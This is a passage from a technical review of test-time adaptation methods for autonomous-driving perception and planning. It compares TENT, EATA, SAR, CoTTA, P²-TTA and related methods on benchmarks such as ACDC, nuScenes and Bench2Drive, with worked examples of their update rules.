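A diffusion planner turns random noise into a path, so one network can produce many different plans. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses the spread of these plans to estimate uncertainty. A simple rule based on this estimate raised the driving score by 1.7% on LAV, a CARLA benchmark whose two test towns are absent from the training data. The gain may be small partly because the spread can be large even in familiar situations. At a fork the network has seen many times, for example, half the plans may go left and half right.

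## Updating perception without labels

AdaRIP learns on the road from an expert's plans, but when a car drives through fog, nobody labels the frames its perception network receives. Test-time adaptation (TTA) updates a trained model during use from unlabelled inputs alone.

### The update loop

The model starts with the parameters $\theta_0$ from its ordinary training. For each frame or small batch of frames $x_t$, it makes a prediction, computes a loss $\mathcal{L}$ that needs no labels, and adjusts its parameters:

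$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_t;\theta_t).$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Methods differ in which parameters they change (from under 1% of the network to all of it) and in the loss, which usually measures the model's confidence or its agreement with a second copy of itself. Most take one step per batch and then discard the batch.

In domain adaptation, an older approach, engineers collect unlabelled images from the new conditions, train the model on them together with the original labelled images, and then freeze its weights. They therefore have to know in advance which conditions the car will meet. The table follows the distinctions in *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) and in the survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026).

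| Approach | What engineers need before use | What the model receives in use | Weights in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain generalisation | labelled images, often from several domains | no special data | fixed |
| Domain adaptation | labelled source images and unlabelled target images | no special data | fixed |
| Test-time training | labelled source images and an extra training task | unlabelled images | change |
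| Fully test-time adaptation | a trained model | unlabelled images from one new domain | change |
| Continual test-time adaptation | a trained model | unlabelled images from changing domains, without boundaries | change |

Test-time training uses an extra task that needs no human labels, such as recognising how far an image is rotated. Continual test-time adaptation (TTA) is the setting that most closely matches a shift that comes without warning.

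### Re-estimating batch-normalisation statistics

Many convolutional networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each feature $g$:

$$\hat g = \gamma\,\frac{g-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a learned scale and shift. An ordinary network keeps using the $\mu$ and $\sigma$ it recorded during training. The simplest form of TTA replaces them with values from the current frames, without computing any gradients.

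Suppose a feature measures edge contrast. In clear training images it has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, and the rear edge of a lorry gives a value of 14. With $\gamma = 2$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the layer's output is $2 \times (14-10)/4 + 0.5 = 2.5$. Fog lowers the mean to 4 and the standard deviation to 1, and the same edge gives 5. With the training statistics the output falls to $2 \times (5-10)/4 + 0.5 = -2$, as if there were hardly any edge, but the fog statistics bring it back to $2 \times (5-4)/1 + 0.5 = 2.5$.

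But the layer cannot distinguish fog from an emptier street. A plain concrete tunnel in clear air might also give a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. The new statistics would then make a faint crack with a value of 5 look like a strong edge.

A few frames also give unreliable statistics. One remedy, which Maharana and colleagues describe, mixes the old and new values:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{N_0}{N_0+n}\,\mu_{\text{source}} + \frac{n}{N_0+n}\,\mu_{\text{new}},$$

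and treats the variance in the same way. $n$ is the number of new images and $N_0$ is a constant that engineers choose. With $N_0 = 15$, one foggy frame moves the mean in the example only from 10 to 9.6, while 15 frames move it to 7. A large $N_0$ protects against an odd frame but delays the correction.

### Minimising entropy

TENT, short for test entropy, adds a learning step. It takes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the current batch and adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to lower the entropy of the model's predictions,

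$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over several classes and zero when it is certain of one. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues chose it because confident predictions had lower error rates on a set of corrupted images. The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the parameters, which limits how far the model can move from its training.

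Entropy contains no information about which class is correct. Take a model with two classes, road and obstacle, and let $z$ be the logit for road minus the logit for obstacle. The probability of road is then $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the gradient of the entropy is

$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,p\,(1-p).$$

A step that lowers entropy therefore always moves $z$ further from zero, whether $z$ is positive or negative. Suppose the model gives a foggy patch a 70% chance of being road, so $z = 0.85$. If each step changes $z$ directly with a learning rate of 1, the probability rises to 87% after five steps and the entropy falls from 0.61 to 0.39, even if the patch actually shows a lorry.

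TENT can still correct mistakes, because all predictions in a batch share the same scales and shifts. Suppose seven patches have a 70% probability of obstacle and three have 45%, and TENT can only add the same number to all ten logits. The seven outweigh the three, so TENT raises every logit, and after two steps at the same learning rate the three also cross 50%. This corrects three errors if all ten patches show a lorry, but introduces three errors if those three patches show road.

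The method worked well on ImageNet-C, a set of everyday photographs with computed corruptions, where it reduced the error rate to 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for new normalisation statistics alone. It failed when a model trained on handwritten digits had to read house numbers in street photographs. The error rate rose from 71.3% without adaptation to 79.8%, while a domain-adaptation method that trained on both kinds of image reached 38.7%. Self-confidence is a poor teacher when most of the initial answers are wrong. (A diagram in the TENT paper adds the entropy gradient to $\gamma$ and $\beta$, and the 2026 survey repeats this, but lowering entropy requires subtracting it.)

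When an object falls outside the model's list of classes, every label the model can choose is wrong. A Fishyscapes network labelled a tiger as a person, and lowering the entropy of that prediction would make the network more confident in the wrong label. Maharana and colleagues restrict their survey to shifts in appearance and describe adaptation to new classes as a largely open problem.

### Filtering frames and looking for flat regions

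EATA keeps TENT's loss but selects the images that contribute to it. In tests by Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, adapting to images with very high entropy could make the model worse, probably because their gradients were unreliable. EATA therefore ignores images whose entropy $H$ is above a threshold $H_0$ and gives the others a weight of

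$$w = e^{H_0 - H}.$$

With $H_0 = 0.5$, this excludes the lorry that the two-class model classified as road with 70% confidence. But a lorry classified as road with 90% confidence has an entropy of 0.33, so it passes the filter and gets a weight of 1.19. The filter therefore keeps confident mistakes like this one, and it also removes correct predictions that have high entropy.

A second filter skips images whose predictions closely resemble the running average of earlier ones, since they would produce nearly the same gradient. This saves computation, and successive frames from a car are often nearly identical. EATA also adds a penalty for moving important parameters away from their original values $\theta_i^0$:

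$$\mathcal{R} = \sum_i \omega_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^0)^2.$$

The importance $\omega_i$ estimates Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's predictions depend on parameter $i$. A parameter that moves by 0.1 adds 1 to the penalty if its importance is 100, but only 0.01 if its importance is 1. Niu and colleagues estimate the importances from a small set of familiar images without human labels, so EATA needs these images as well as the trained model.

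SAR combines an entropy filter like EATA's, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023), with a search for parameters where entropy stays low even after a small disturbance:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert_2 \le r} H(x;\theta+\Delta).$$

The inner step finds the change $\Delta$, no larger than $r$, that raises the entropy most. The outer step then lowers the entropy there. Suppose two settings of the parameters both give an entropy of 0.3, but the worst such change raises it to 0.9 for the first and 0.35 for the second. TENT's objective is the same for both, while SAR's is lower for the second. One bad gradient does less damage where the entropy is flat, as it is around the second setting, but the model can also be consistently wrong in a flat region.

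### Averaging a teacher and restoring weights

CoTTA, introduced by Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, was the first well-known method for a continually changing stream. It uses two copies of the network. The student, with parameters $\theta$, learns to match the predictions $p'_c$ of the teacher, with parameters $\theta'$, and the teacher slowly follows the student:

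$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_c p'_c \ln p_c, \qquad \theta' \leftarrow \lambda\theta' + (1-\lambda)\theta.$$

Methods of this kind typically set $\lambda$ to 0.999, so a single bad update to the student barely changes the teacher. The teacher also supplies the final prediction. When the unadapted model has low confidence on an image, the teacher averages its predictions over several altered copies, such as enlarged and mirrored ones.

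After each update, CoTTA returns a random selection of the student's weights $W$ to their original values $W_0$:

$$W \leftarrow M \odot W_0 + (1-M)\odot W.$$

Here $\odot$ denotes element-wise multiplication, and each element of the mask $M$ is 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. About 37% of the weights have never been reset after 100 updates, and fewer than 2% after 400. The resets limit how far errors can build up, and for the same reason they limit how much the student can learn from a long spell of fog.

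On CIFAR-10-C, a set of small corrupted photographs, the teacher reduced the error rate from TENT's 20.7% to 18.3%. Averaging over altered copies then reduced it to 17.4%, and random restoration to 16.2%.

### Segmentation over repeated ACDC conditions

Wang, Fink and colleagues also designed the usual test on driving images. A SegFormer-B5 segmentation network trained on Cityscapes receives unlabelled ACDC images one at a time, first 400 in fog, then 400 at night, 400 in rain and 400 in snow. The sequence repeats ten times, and the network gets no signal when the conditions change. The table gives the mIoU.

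| Method | Fog, round 1 | Night, round 1 | Rain, round 1 | Snow, round 1 | Mean, round 1 | Mean, round 10 | Mean, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 69.1% | 40.3% | 59.7% | 57.8% | 56.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| New batch-normalisation statistics | 62.3% | 38.0% | 54.6% | 53.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| TENT | 69.0% | 40.2% | 60.1% | 57.3% | 56.7% | 47.8% | 52.3% |
| CoTTA | 70.9% | 41.2% | 62.4% | 59.7% | 58.6% | 58.6% | 58.6% |

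The two simpler methods did worse than no adaptation. SegFormer is a transformer with only one batch-normalisation layer, which had to take its statistics from a single image. Its other normalisation layers rescale each image separately and have no stored statistics to replace. *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview* (2026) found a smaller loss of 0.7 to 1.4 points from single-image statistics under a different protocol. TENT started level with the unadapted model and then deteriorated, a problem discussed in the section on unannounced shifts.

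CoTTA gained 1.9 points, but only 0.9 at night in the first round, where improvement was most needed. Its average was the same in the tenth round as in the first, which is good evidence of stability but suggests that the network learned little from repeated visits. Part of the gain may come from averaging over resized and mirrored copies, which an unadapted network could do too. The table has no row for an unadapted network with this averaging, so the effect of averaging can't be separated from that of adaptation.

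Later methods gained more. The best result in the 2026 survey is 62.2%, from *Hybrid-TTA* (2024), which chooses between ways of updating the network for each image. *Instance-Aware Test-Time Segmentation for Continual Domain Shifts* (2025), which refines the network's provisional labels separately for each image and class, reports 62.9%, 6.2 points above the unadapted network. *Dance Across Shifts* (2026) improved from 61.7% to 62.1% over three rounds, using a small number of labelled synthetic images. The best score has moved by less than a point since 2024, and even that difference is uncertain, because Maharana and colleagues list CoTTA at 59.3%, 0.7 points above its original result.

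Calculating an exact recovery rate requires SegFormer's score in clear conditions. If that score is close to the 80.4% that HRNet reached on Cityscapes, CoTTA recovered about 8% of the loss and the 62.9% method about 26%. *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (2026) used domain adaptation, training on unlabelled ACDC images beforehand, and reached 72.9% on ACDC's test set. The networks and protocols differ, but the ten-point gap between this result and the 62.9% method suggests that knowing the conditions in advance is valuable. An operator who expects fog therefore has reason to collect foggy images before relying on the car to adapt by itself.

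### Detection with cameras and lidar

Entropy minimisation has an additional problem in object detection. If a detector misses a cyclist, it has usually classified that part of the image as background, perhaps with high confidence. Minimising entropy would then increase its confidence in the wrong classification.

*Continual Adaptation* (2025) tested a standard camera detector, Faster R-CNN, on simulated weather. Without adaptation, its detection score was 35.5% on clear nights, 33.4% in daytime fog, 29.6% in rain at dusk and 13.2% in rain at night. With a score as low as the last, a method that learns from its own output would have few correct detections to start from. The study's own method generates some of the network's parameters from the current environment, so it can produce different settings for fog and night rain instead of repeatedly overwriting one set.

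Lidar has received less attention in this literature. Maharana and colleagues cite work on point clouds but compare methods only on images. Their suggestion that fog may degrade a camera but leave lidar largely unaffected looks too optimistic, because distant objects lost almost all of their echo in Robo3D's simulated fog. Updating the network cannot restore points that the sensor did not record. Adaptation seems more promising after a change of lidar model, when the objects are still in the scan but the pattern of points is different.

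### How much is left for a frozen foundation model to gain

The ACDC results start from a network trained on one set of daytime streets, whereas a vision foundation model is pretrained on much broader data. *Stronger, Fewer, & Superior* (2023) trained segmentation networks only on computer-generated streets and tested them on three datasets of real ones. With a frozen DINOv2 encoder, the average mIoU was 63.4%. The paper's method, Rein, adds a small set of trainable parameters between the frozen layers, which raised the average to 65.2%. Neither version changed during the test.

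However, models with frozen features still perform substantially worse in bad weather, which leaves room for adaptation to improve them. In *Time2General* (2026), a Rein model trained on another driving dataset scored 53.7% on clear Cityscapes images and 37.1% after simulated weather corruptions were added, a relative drop of 31%.

It is unclear how much of that current methods would recover. In tests on ACDC that started from an ordinary network trained on Cityscapes, the method in *Instance-Aware Test-Time Segmentation for Continual Domain Shifts* scored 6.2 points above the unadapted network, but TENT scored 4.4 points below it over the ten rounds run by Wang, Fink and colleagues. A stronger starting model has more performance to lose from a bad update.

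Another option is to change the image instead of the weights. *Test-Time Modification* (2025) uses an image-generating model to redraw each test image in familiar conditions, for example by removing snow, before a fixed network segments it. The improvement was larger for small networks such as DeepLabV3+ than for stronger ones, which fits the idea that a better starting model has fewer errors to correct. The method also introduces a risk for driving, since a generator that removes snow might also remove a pale, distant pedestrian.

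On navdream, planners with a frozen DINOv3 encoder lost only about 1% of their score when the street's appearance changed, so even perfect adaptation could have added very little. The case for adaptation is stronger where a good frozen encoder still fails, as in severe weather. These studies use different training data and tests, so their gains can't be added together. A direct comparison would run the same frozen encoder through the repeated ACDC sequence twice, first with no updates and then with updates only to the layers after the encoder.

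### Computing cost and delay

Updating the normalisation statistics adds almost no computation because the network calculates them during its ordinary forward pass. TENT adds one gradient computation per image. EATA computes gradients only for images that pass its filters, while SAR needs roughly two gradient computations per update, one to find the worst disturbance and one to correct for it.

CoTTA needs far more memory and computation. It keeps a student, a teacher and the original weights in memory, and Maharana and colleagues estimate that teacher-student methods roughly double memory use. On ACDC, the altered copies came in seven sizes, from half to twice the normal width and height, with mirroring. If the teacher processes every size both mirrored and unmirrored, it handles about 25 times as many pixels as in a single pass at normal size. *Hybrid-TTA* found that CoTTA was still much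 slower than its own method even without these copies. According to the survey, Hybrid-TTA is about 20 times as fast as comparable methods.

Even a fast update can take effect slowly, because the model must first collect a batch of images. TENT's image-classification tests used batches of at least 64 images. A camera running at ten frames a second takes 6.4 seconds to collect 64 images, and a car at 50 km/h travels 89 metres in that time. TENT also makes its predictions before the update, so the gradient step helps only from the next batch onwards. Smaller batches fill sooner but give noisier statistics.

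In CoTTA, the slow teacher causes a further delay. Even if the student found ideal weights for fog immediately and kept them, a teacher with $\lambda = 0.999$ would need 693 updates, or 69 seconds at ten updates a second, to move halfway towards them. A higher learning rate cannot shorten this delay, and *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) found that CoTTA was highly sensitive to the learning rate on simulated drives from day to night.

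## Updating prediction and planning while driving

The updates in the previous section make a network more confident in its labels, which can make the planner's path worse. Suppose a detector in fog gives a grey shape a 60% chance of being a parked van, and the planner slows down slightly. An entropy update raises the estimate to 95%, and the planner steers into the next lane to pass the shape. If the shape is a shadow, the plan is worse even though the loss has fallen. Even a justified rise in confidence can make the path worse, because the planning layers were trained on the features that perception produced before the update.

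In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested the planner UniAD with heavy pixel noise in its camera images. Lowering the entropy of its object detections reduced the collision rate of its plans from 0.81% to 0.70% at one second ahead, but raised it from 0.83% to 0.91% at two seconds ahead.

### Waiting to see where other cars went

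A car can check its motion predictions without human labelling once the predicted period has passed. Three seconds after predicting a van's path for the next three seconds, the car can compare its prediction with the path the van took. Earlier online methods mostly used this comparison to update only the last layer of the network, because updating the deeper layers on a few delayed examples could damage them.

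The method in Park, Jeong and colleagues (2024), *T4P*, updates the deeper layers too, by adding a second task. It hides parts of the observed paths and lane lines and trains the network to rebuild them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$ is the squared error of the closest of six predicted paths, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}}$ is the squared error of the rebuilt parts. Rebuilding a hidden path requires the network to use the lanes and the other vehicles, which makes it less likely to just memorise the last few examples.

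T4P also learns the habits of individual road users. It gives each one a token, a short list of numbers that changes with every update while that road user is in view. At the end of a scene, T4P averages the tokens for each class, such as cyclists, and each road user in the next scene starts with the average for its class.

Park and colleagues trained the model on one driving dataset and tested it on another. In three tests with three-second predictions, the average error of the predicted path closest to the actual one was 0.42 metres, compared with 0.96 metres for a model that did not adapt. In three tests with six-second predictions, it was 0.77 metres, compared with 0.97 metres. Doubling the prediction length also doubles the wait to observe the whole actual path, but the two groups of tests use different pairs of datasets, so the wait may not explain the smaller gain. MEK, an earlier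 online method, was less accurate with a shorter wait. In the three-second tests, its error was 0.69 metres when it waited for the whole path and 0.91 metres when it used only the first half.

The tests measured prediction accuracy, not driving performance, and took the paths that road users actually followed from the datasets' recorded tracks. A car in fog would have to get those paths from its own perception system, which the fog would already have impaired.

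### Agreement among candidate paths

*Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) uses a signal that is available immediately, the planner's uncertainty about direction. Its base planner, Hydra-MDP, scores 8,192 fixed paths and follows the one with the highest score. In one roundabout scene, the highest-scoring path turned slightly left into oncoming traffic, although most similar paths had low scores. Centaur is meant to correct such outliers by reducing the planner's uncertainty.

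It takes a sample of the paths and sorts them into five groups, from sharp left to sharp right. The sum of the scores in group $a$, divided by the total, gives a probability $p_a$, and the cluster entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{a=1}^{5} p_a \ln p_a.$$

The entropy is 1.37 if the groups have 5%, 30%, 25%, 35% and 5% of the score, and falls to 1.01 if their shares are 5%, 10%, 10%, 70% and 5%. The grouping matters because neighbouring paths get almost the same score, so minimising the entropy over single paths would steer the planner away from directions with many near-identical paths, such as straight ahead.

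Before each plan, Centaur takes one gradient step to lower this entropy, using the average of the gradients from up to four earlier frames. Averaging limits the influence of any one odd frame, and a second processor can compute the gradients while the planner runs.

On navtest, the standard NAVSIM test set, Centaur raised the planner's score from 90.3 to 92.6, compared with 94.8 for human drivers. With an ungrouped entropy the score was 91.8, so the grouping accounted for 0.8 of the 2.3-point gain. Sima and colleagues also compared Centaur with a fallback layer that replaces uncertain plans with preset safe ones. The fallback scored 63 to 66, because progress fell from 86.5% to 13% or less. It was a weak baseline, since it must have replaced most of the plans.

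Centaur's gain on navtest is evidence of better planning in general, but not of recovery from unfamiliar conditions, because navtest does not isolate distribution shift. Like TENT, Centaur can also strengthen a wrong first choice.

In *EvoPSF* (Jin, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a simpler entropy update raised the collision rate of another planner, SparseDrive, from 0.097% to 0.131% on ordinary nuScenes drives. The rate also rose in new cities and in simulated rain, fog and snow. These results show that minimising a planner's uncertainty is not always safe, but they don't refute Centaur, because the two studies differ in planner, data and update.

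### Uncertainty as a trigger

EvoPSF uses the planner's entropy only to decide when to learn. When the entropy over candidate plans exceeds a threshold, it selects the 35 road users that receive the most attention from the planner. It compares their predicted next positions with their detected positions in the next frame, half a second later on nuScenes, and updates the model to reduce the difference. It ignores detections with a confidence of 0.5 or less.

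The gains were small. SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 0.38% to 0.34% when it was trained in Boston and tested in Singapore, and from 0.20% to 0.18% when it was trained in Singapore and tested in Boston. In simulated fog it fell from 0.763% to 0.749%, a recovery rate of about 2%, given that the collision rate in clear conditions was 0.097%. In simulated rain the recovery rate was 40%, but the collision rate fell by only 0.021 percentage points, or about one plan in 5,000.

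EvoPSF's low collision rate depends mostly on its confidence filter. In the test from Singapore to Boston, removing the filter raised the collision rate from 0.18% to 0.55% and lowered the detection score from 0.12 to 0.02. The detector scored 0.42 on the standard test, so even with the filter, the method was learning from a detector that performed poorly in the new city. The trigger mattered much less. Updating on every frame, instead of only when triggered, raised the collision rate from 0.177% to 0.182% and added only 2% to the running time.

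LoRD (2025), which Fang and colleagues cite, adapts differentiable driving policies with small corrections. In these policies, gradients can pass from the final plan back through the earlier stages, so an error in the plan can be used to adjust those stages.

### Two signals and a veto

The method that Fang and colleagues propose, P²-TTA, combines perception entropy with a check on the car's own earlier plan. Its loss is

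$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(q_i) + \lambda\,\lVert \hat p(\theta) - p_{\text{obs}} \rVert^2.$$

$H(q_i)$ is the entropy of one perception output with confidence $q_i$. $\hat p(\theta)$ is the car's current position according to the previous frame's plan, and $p_{\text{obs}}$ is its actual current position. If the plan put the car 7 metres ahead but it is 6.4 metres ahead and 0.3 metres to the left, the second term is $0.6^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.45$. The weight $\lambda$ is 1 by default.

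Each update has four steps:

1. An optimiser called Adam proposes new values for the scales and shifts in selected normalisation layers.
2. P²-TTA clips each value to within 0.005 of an averaged copy of the parameters.
3. It plans again from the previous frame with the clipped values. It keeps them only if the new plan comes closer to the observed position, and otherwise restores the old ones.
4. The averaged copy moves a fifth of the way towards the result.

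Suppose a parameter and its average both start at 1.000. Adam's first step is about as large as its learning rate of 0.01, so it would raise the parameter to 1.010. Clipping reduces this to 1.005, and the average moves to 1.001, so the upper limit for the next frame is 1.006. A parameter that reached the limit in every frame would drift by 0.1 in 100 frames, so clipping slows drift without limiting the total.

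An update takes 20 milliseconds on average and 47 for UniAD, on a data-centre processor. It changes about 0.01% of the parameters. (The paper's text gives 0.11%, but its own parameter counts yield the smaller figure.)

### Recovery under severe noise

The main test adds Gaussian noise, a random error in every pixel, at the highest of five severity levels. The table gives the share of plans that lead to a collision. It also gives the path error, which is the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's recorded path.

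| Planner | Collisions, clean / noisy / adapted | Collision recovery | Path error, clean / noisy / adapted (m) | Path-error recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 1.61% / 5.13% / 4.03% | 31.3% | 3.28 / 5.29 / 4.60 | 34.3% |
| UniAD | 0.29% / 0.95% / 0.72% | 34.8% | 0.94 / 1.38 / 1.25 | 29.5% |
| DistillDrive | 0.07% / 0.31% / 0.28% | 12.5% | 0.58 / 0.80 / 0.76 | 18.2% |
| SparseDrive | 0.30% / 1.30% / 0.85% | 45.5% | 1.13 / 1.50 / 1.40 | 26.5% |
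| DiffusionDrive | 0.08% / 0.29% / 0.23% | 28.6% | 0.57 / 0.77 / 0.74 | 15.0% |
| CoIRL-AD | 0.18% / 0.25% / 0.23% | 27.3% | 0.63 / 0.65 / 0.63 | 94.8% |

The average recovery is 36.4% for path error and 30.0% for collisions. The path-error average would be 24.7% without CoIRL-AD, which recovers nearly all of a two-centimetre loss. SparseDrive's row uses a different scoring rule from the rest. In a separate test under the same noise, SparseDrive's collision recovery was 27.3%, and using that figure would lower the collision average to 27%. Even after adaptation, UniAD's plans collide about two and a half times as often as they do with clean images.

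On NAVSIM, updating recovered an average of only 9.3% of the lost score across seven planners, raising their scores by 0.2 to 0.8 points. One planner recovered 30% of a one-point loss, and the other six averaged 5.9%. Each NAVSIM sample allows only one update before planning, whereas on nuScenes the updates accumulate through a scene. UniAD recovered nothing in the first five frames of a scene (2.5 seconds), then 17% in the next five and 27% by frames 31 to 35. The parameters also reset at each scene boundary, which implicitly tells the method that a new scene has begun, an issue the next section discusses.

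Gaussian noise is an artificial shift, so the tests in new cities are more relevant to real driving. Fang and colleagues trained SparseDrive on Boston and tested it in three districts of Singapore. The collision rate fell from 0.45% to 0.25% in one district, 0.51% to 0.47% in another and 0.10% to 0.06% in the third. These results look better overall than EvoPSF's for the same planner, also transferred from Boston to Singapore, although the training and test splits differ.

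### What each signal contributes

The next table shows UniAD's results under the same noise when parts of the method were removed. "Safeguards" means the averaged copy, the clipping and the rejection of updates.

| Version | Path-error recovery | Collision recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy only, no safeguards | 11.4% | 4.5% |
| Motion only, no safeguards | 13.6% | 4.5% |
| Both signals, no safeguards | 13.6% | 21.2% |
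| Entropy only, with safeguards | 1.4% | 18.9% |
| Motion only, with safeguards | 20.2% | −6.3% |
| Both signals, without rejection | 21.5% | −1.5% |
| Full method | 29.5% | 34.8% |

With the safeguards on, the motion signal alone brought plans closer to the recorded path but raised the collision rate from 0.95% to 0.99%. This is probably because the motion term contains only the car's own position, so a plan half a metre too far left has the same loss as one half a metre too far right, even if there is a cyclist on the left. Perception entropy alone reduced collisions but barely improved path accuracy.

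The ST-P3 planner did not show this strong interaction. Without safeguards, either signal alone recovered at least 26% of both losses, and combining them raised collision recovery to 32%. Adding the safeguards then improved path recovery but slightly lowered collision recovery.

The choice of signal also accounts for much of P²-TTA's lead over older methods. On UniAD, TENT recovered 2.3% of the path error with its original entropy loss and 15.6% with P²-TTA's loss. The same change raised EATA's collision recovery from 16.7% to 31.8%, close to the 34.8% of the full P²-TTA method. SAR's path accuracy improved, but its collision recovery fell. CoTTA was tested only with P²-TTA's loss and recovered 2.5% of the path error and 19.8% of the collisions.

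### A recorded driver as teacher

On nuScenes, the "observed motion" is that of the human who drove the recording car, because the planner under test never moves the car. $p_{\text{obs}}$ is therefore in effect an expert label that arrives one frame late. It resembles the expert labels in AdaRIP, except that it is available in every frame without a request. This may be why P²-TTA slightly improved the planners even on clean images, where path error fell by 1.9% on average and collisions by 3.4%.

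The signal is much less useful when the planner is in control. Suppose noise makes a planner plan a swerve one metre to the left, towards a parked lorry. In the recording, the human stayed in the lane, so the observed position differs from the plan and the update corrects the error. On the road, the car follows the plan, so its motion matches the plan and the loss does not reflect the mistake.

The rejection rule makes this worse. If the car follows its plan exactly, the motion term is already zero and no new parameters can reduce it. P²-TTA would then reject every update, including useful ones from perception entropy. A real car never follows its plan exactly, but the difference comes mostly from steering and braking delays or slipping tyres. This difference could help a planner learn that a road is icy, but not that its chosen path was dangerous.

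The signal would still be useful if a human drove while the planner ran in the background. The problem is also smaller for T4P and EvoPSF, which use the motion of other road users, because the planner does not control those road users, although they may react to it.

The car also needs to know its position and heading accurately. With blurred images and a typical position error of up to 1 metre, UniAD recovered 57% to 72% of its lost path accuracy. It recovered only 4% when the position error was 2 metres and the heading error was 5 degrees, and none when they were 4 metres and 10 degrees.

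### Closed-loop trials

Fang and colleagues also ran P²-TTA in closed loop on ten Bench2Drive routes with the same severe noise. The driving score combines route completion with penalties for infractions. Each cell shows results for clean images, noisy images, and noisy images with adaptation.

| Planner | Driving score | Successful routes out of ten | Routes with a collision out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
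| DriveTransformer | 55.3 / 38.7 / 43.7 | 3 / 3 / 3 | 5 / 7 / 7 |
| TCP-traj | 54.6 / 52.1 / 56.0 | 2 / 2 / 2 | 6 / 7 / 6 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 82.6 / 40.6 / 45.3 | 6 / 1 / 1 | 2 / 8 / 8 |
| TransFuser++ | 73.4 / 50.0 / 59.3 | 4 / 2 / 2 | 3 / 7 / 4 |
| SimLingo | 89.0 / 68.6 / 74.2 | 7 / 4 / 6 | 2 / 4 / 3 |

Adaptation raised the driving score for all five planners, by 5.7 points on average, recovering 27% of their combined loss. Across the 50 planner-route pairs, noise raised the number with a collision from 18 to 33, and adaptation lowered it to 28. Adaptation also made two more routes successful, both with SimLingo.

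This is useful evidence that the method can help when the car follows its own plans, but the real effect is probably smaller than reported. Where several configurations were available, the table lists the one with the highest adapted score, so some of the gain may be due to chance. TCP-traj scored higher with noise and adaptation than with clean images, which suggests that differences of a point or two mean little. The trial also did not test the two signals separately. Running the motion signal alone in closed loop would show whether it still works without a human driver to copy.

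In *BridgeSim*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapt planners for closed-loop driving without using the car's past motion as a training signal. They start with planners trained to match recordings. They attribute these planners' closed-loop failures partly to unfamiliar images but mainly to a training objective that does not account for how traffic reacts.

For the images, a separate network converts the features of simulated scenes into features like those of real ones. It learns beforehand from matched pairs of images, so engineers must know both domains in advance. For the plans, no weights change. The system scores each candidate path with

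$$\hat Q = R_k + \gamma^k\,\mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+k})] - \gamma^H\,\mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+H})].$$

$R_k$ is the reward over the $k$ steps the car drives before it plans again, $V(s)$ is the expected future reward from situation $s$, and $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. The last term removes everything beyond the planning horizon $H$, where the predictions are least reliable. The car keeps the unused part of its old plan unless a new candidate scores higher over the same steps, which stops it from switching needlessly between plans.

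The trials used scenarios from a set of 421, with simulated traffic that reacted to the car. With adaptation, the driving score rose from 45 to 63 for DiffusionDrive, from 32 to 54 for DiffusionDriveV2 and from 60 to 79 for a planner called RAP. The gains were 14 to 20 points when the traffic was deliberately hostile. Without adaptation, DiffusionDriveV2 scored much lower than DiffusionDrive, even though it does better on NAVSIM's open-loop measure, so open-loop results can be a poor guide to how a planner drives in reactive traffic.

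These gains are larger than P²-TTA's, but the scorer uses information that P²-TTA lacks. It assumes an accurate map and known speeds and accelerations for nearby vehicles. It also ranks paths by EPDMS, which is part of the driving score, so some of the improvement may come from optimising part of the test metric. In eight-second trials with replayed traffic, DiffusionDrive's driving score rose from 43 to 68, but the measure of how smoothly its plans continued the car's recent motion fell from 92 to 36.

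## How adaptation behaves when the shift is unannounced

An announcement of a shift would give an adaptation routine information about when to start learning, how fast to learn, when to discard what it has learned and when to go back to its original weights. On the road, the routine usually has none of this information.

Many published tests give the model some information about the shift. P²-TTA went back to its original parameters at the start of every nuScenes scene, and Sun and colleagues ran TENT separately on each SHIFT sequence. Methods tested on ImageNet-C traditionally adapt to one corruption at a time. *Tempora* (2026), a study of nine methods under time limits, still resets the model between corruptions. Each reset removes the damage from earlier mistakes, and the model never has to handle old conditions returning after it has adapted to new ones.

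The repeated ACDC sequence has no resets, but every condition lasts exactly 400 images. In the paper that introduces the DPCore method, Maharana and colleagues describe a harder pattern, in which conditions return at irregular times and last for varying periods. It exposes three problems: some conditions end before the model converges, new learning overwrites old, and what the model learned in one condition can do harm in another.

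### Learning when nothing has changed

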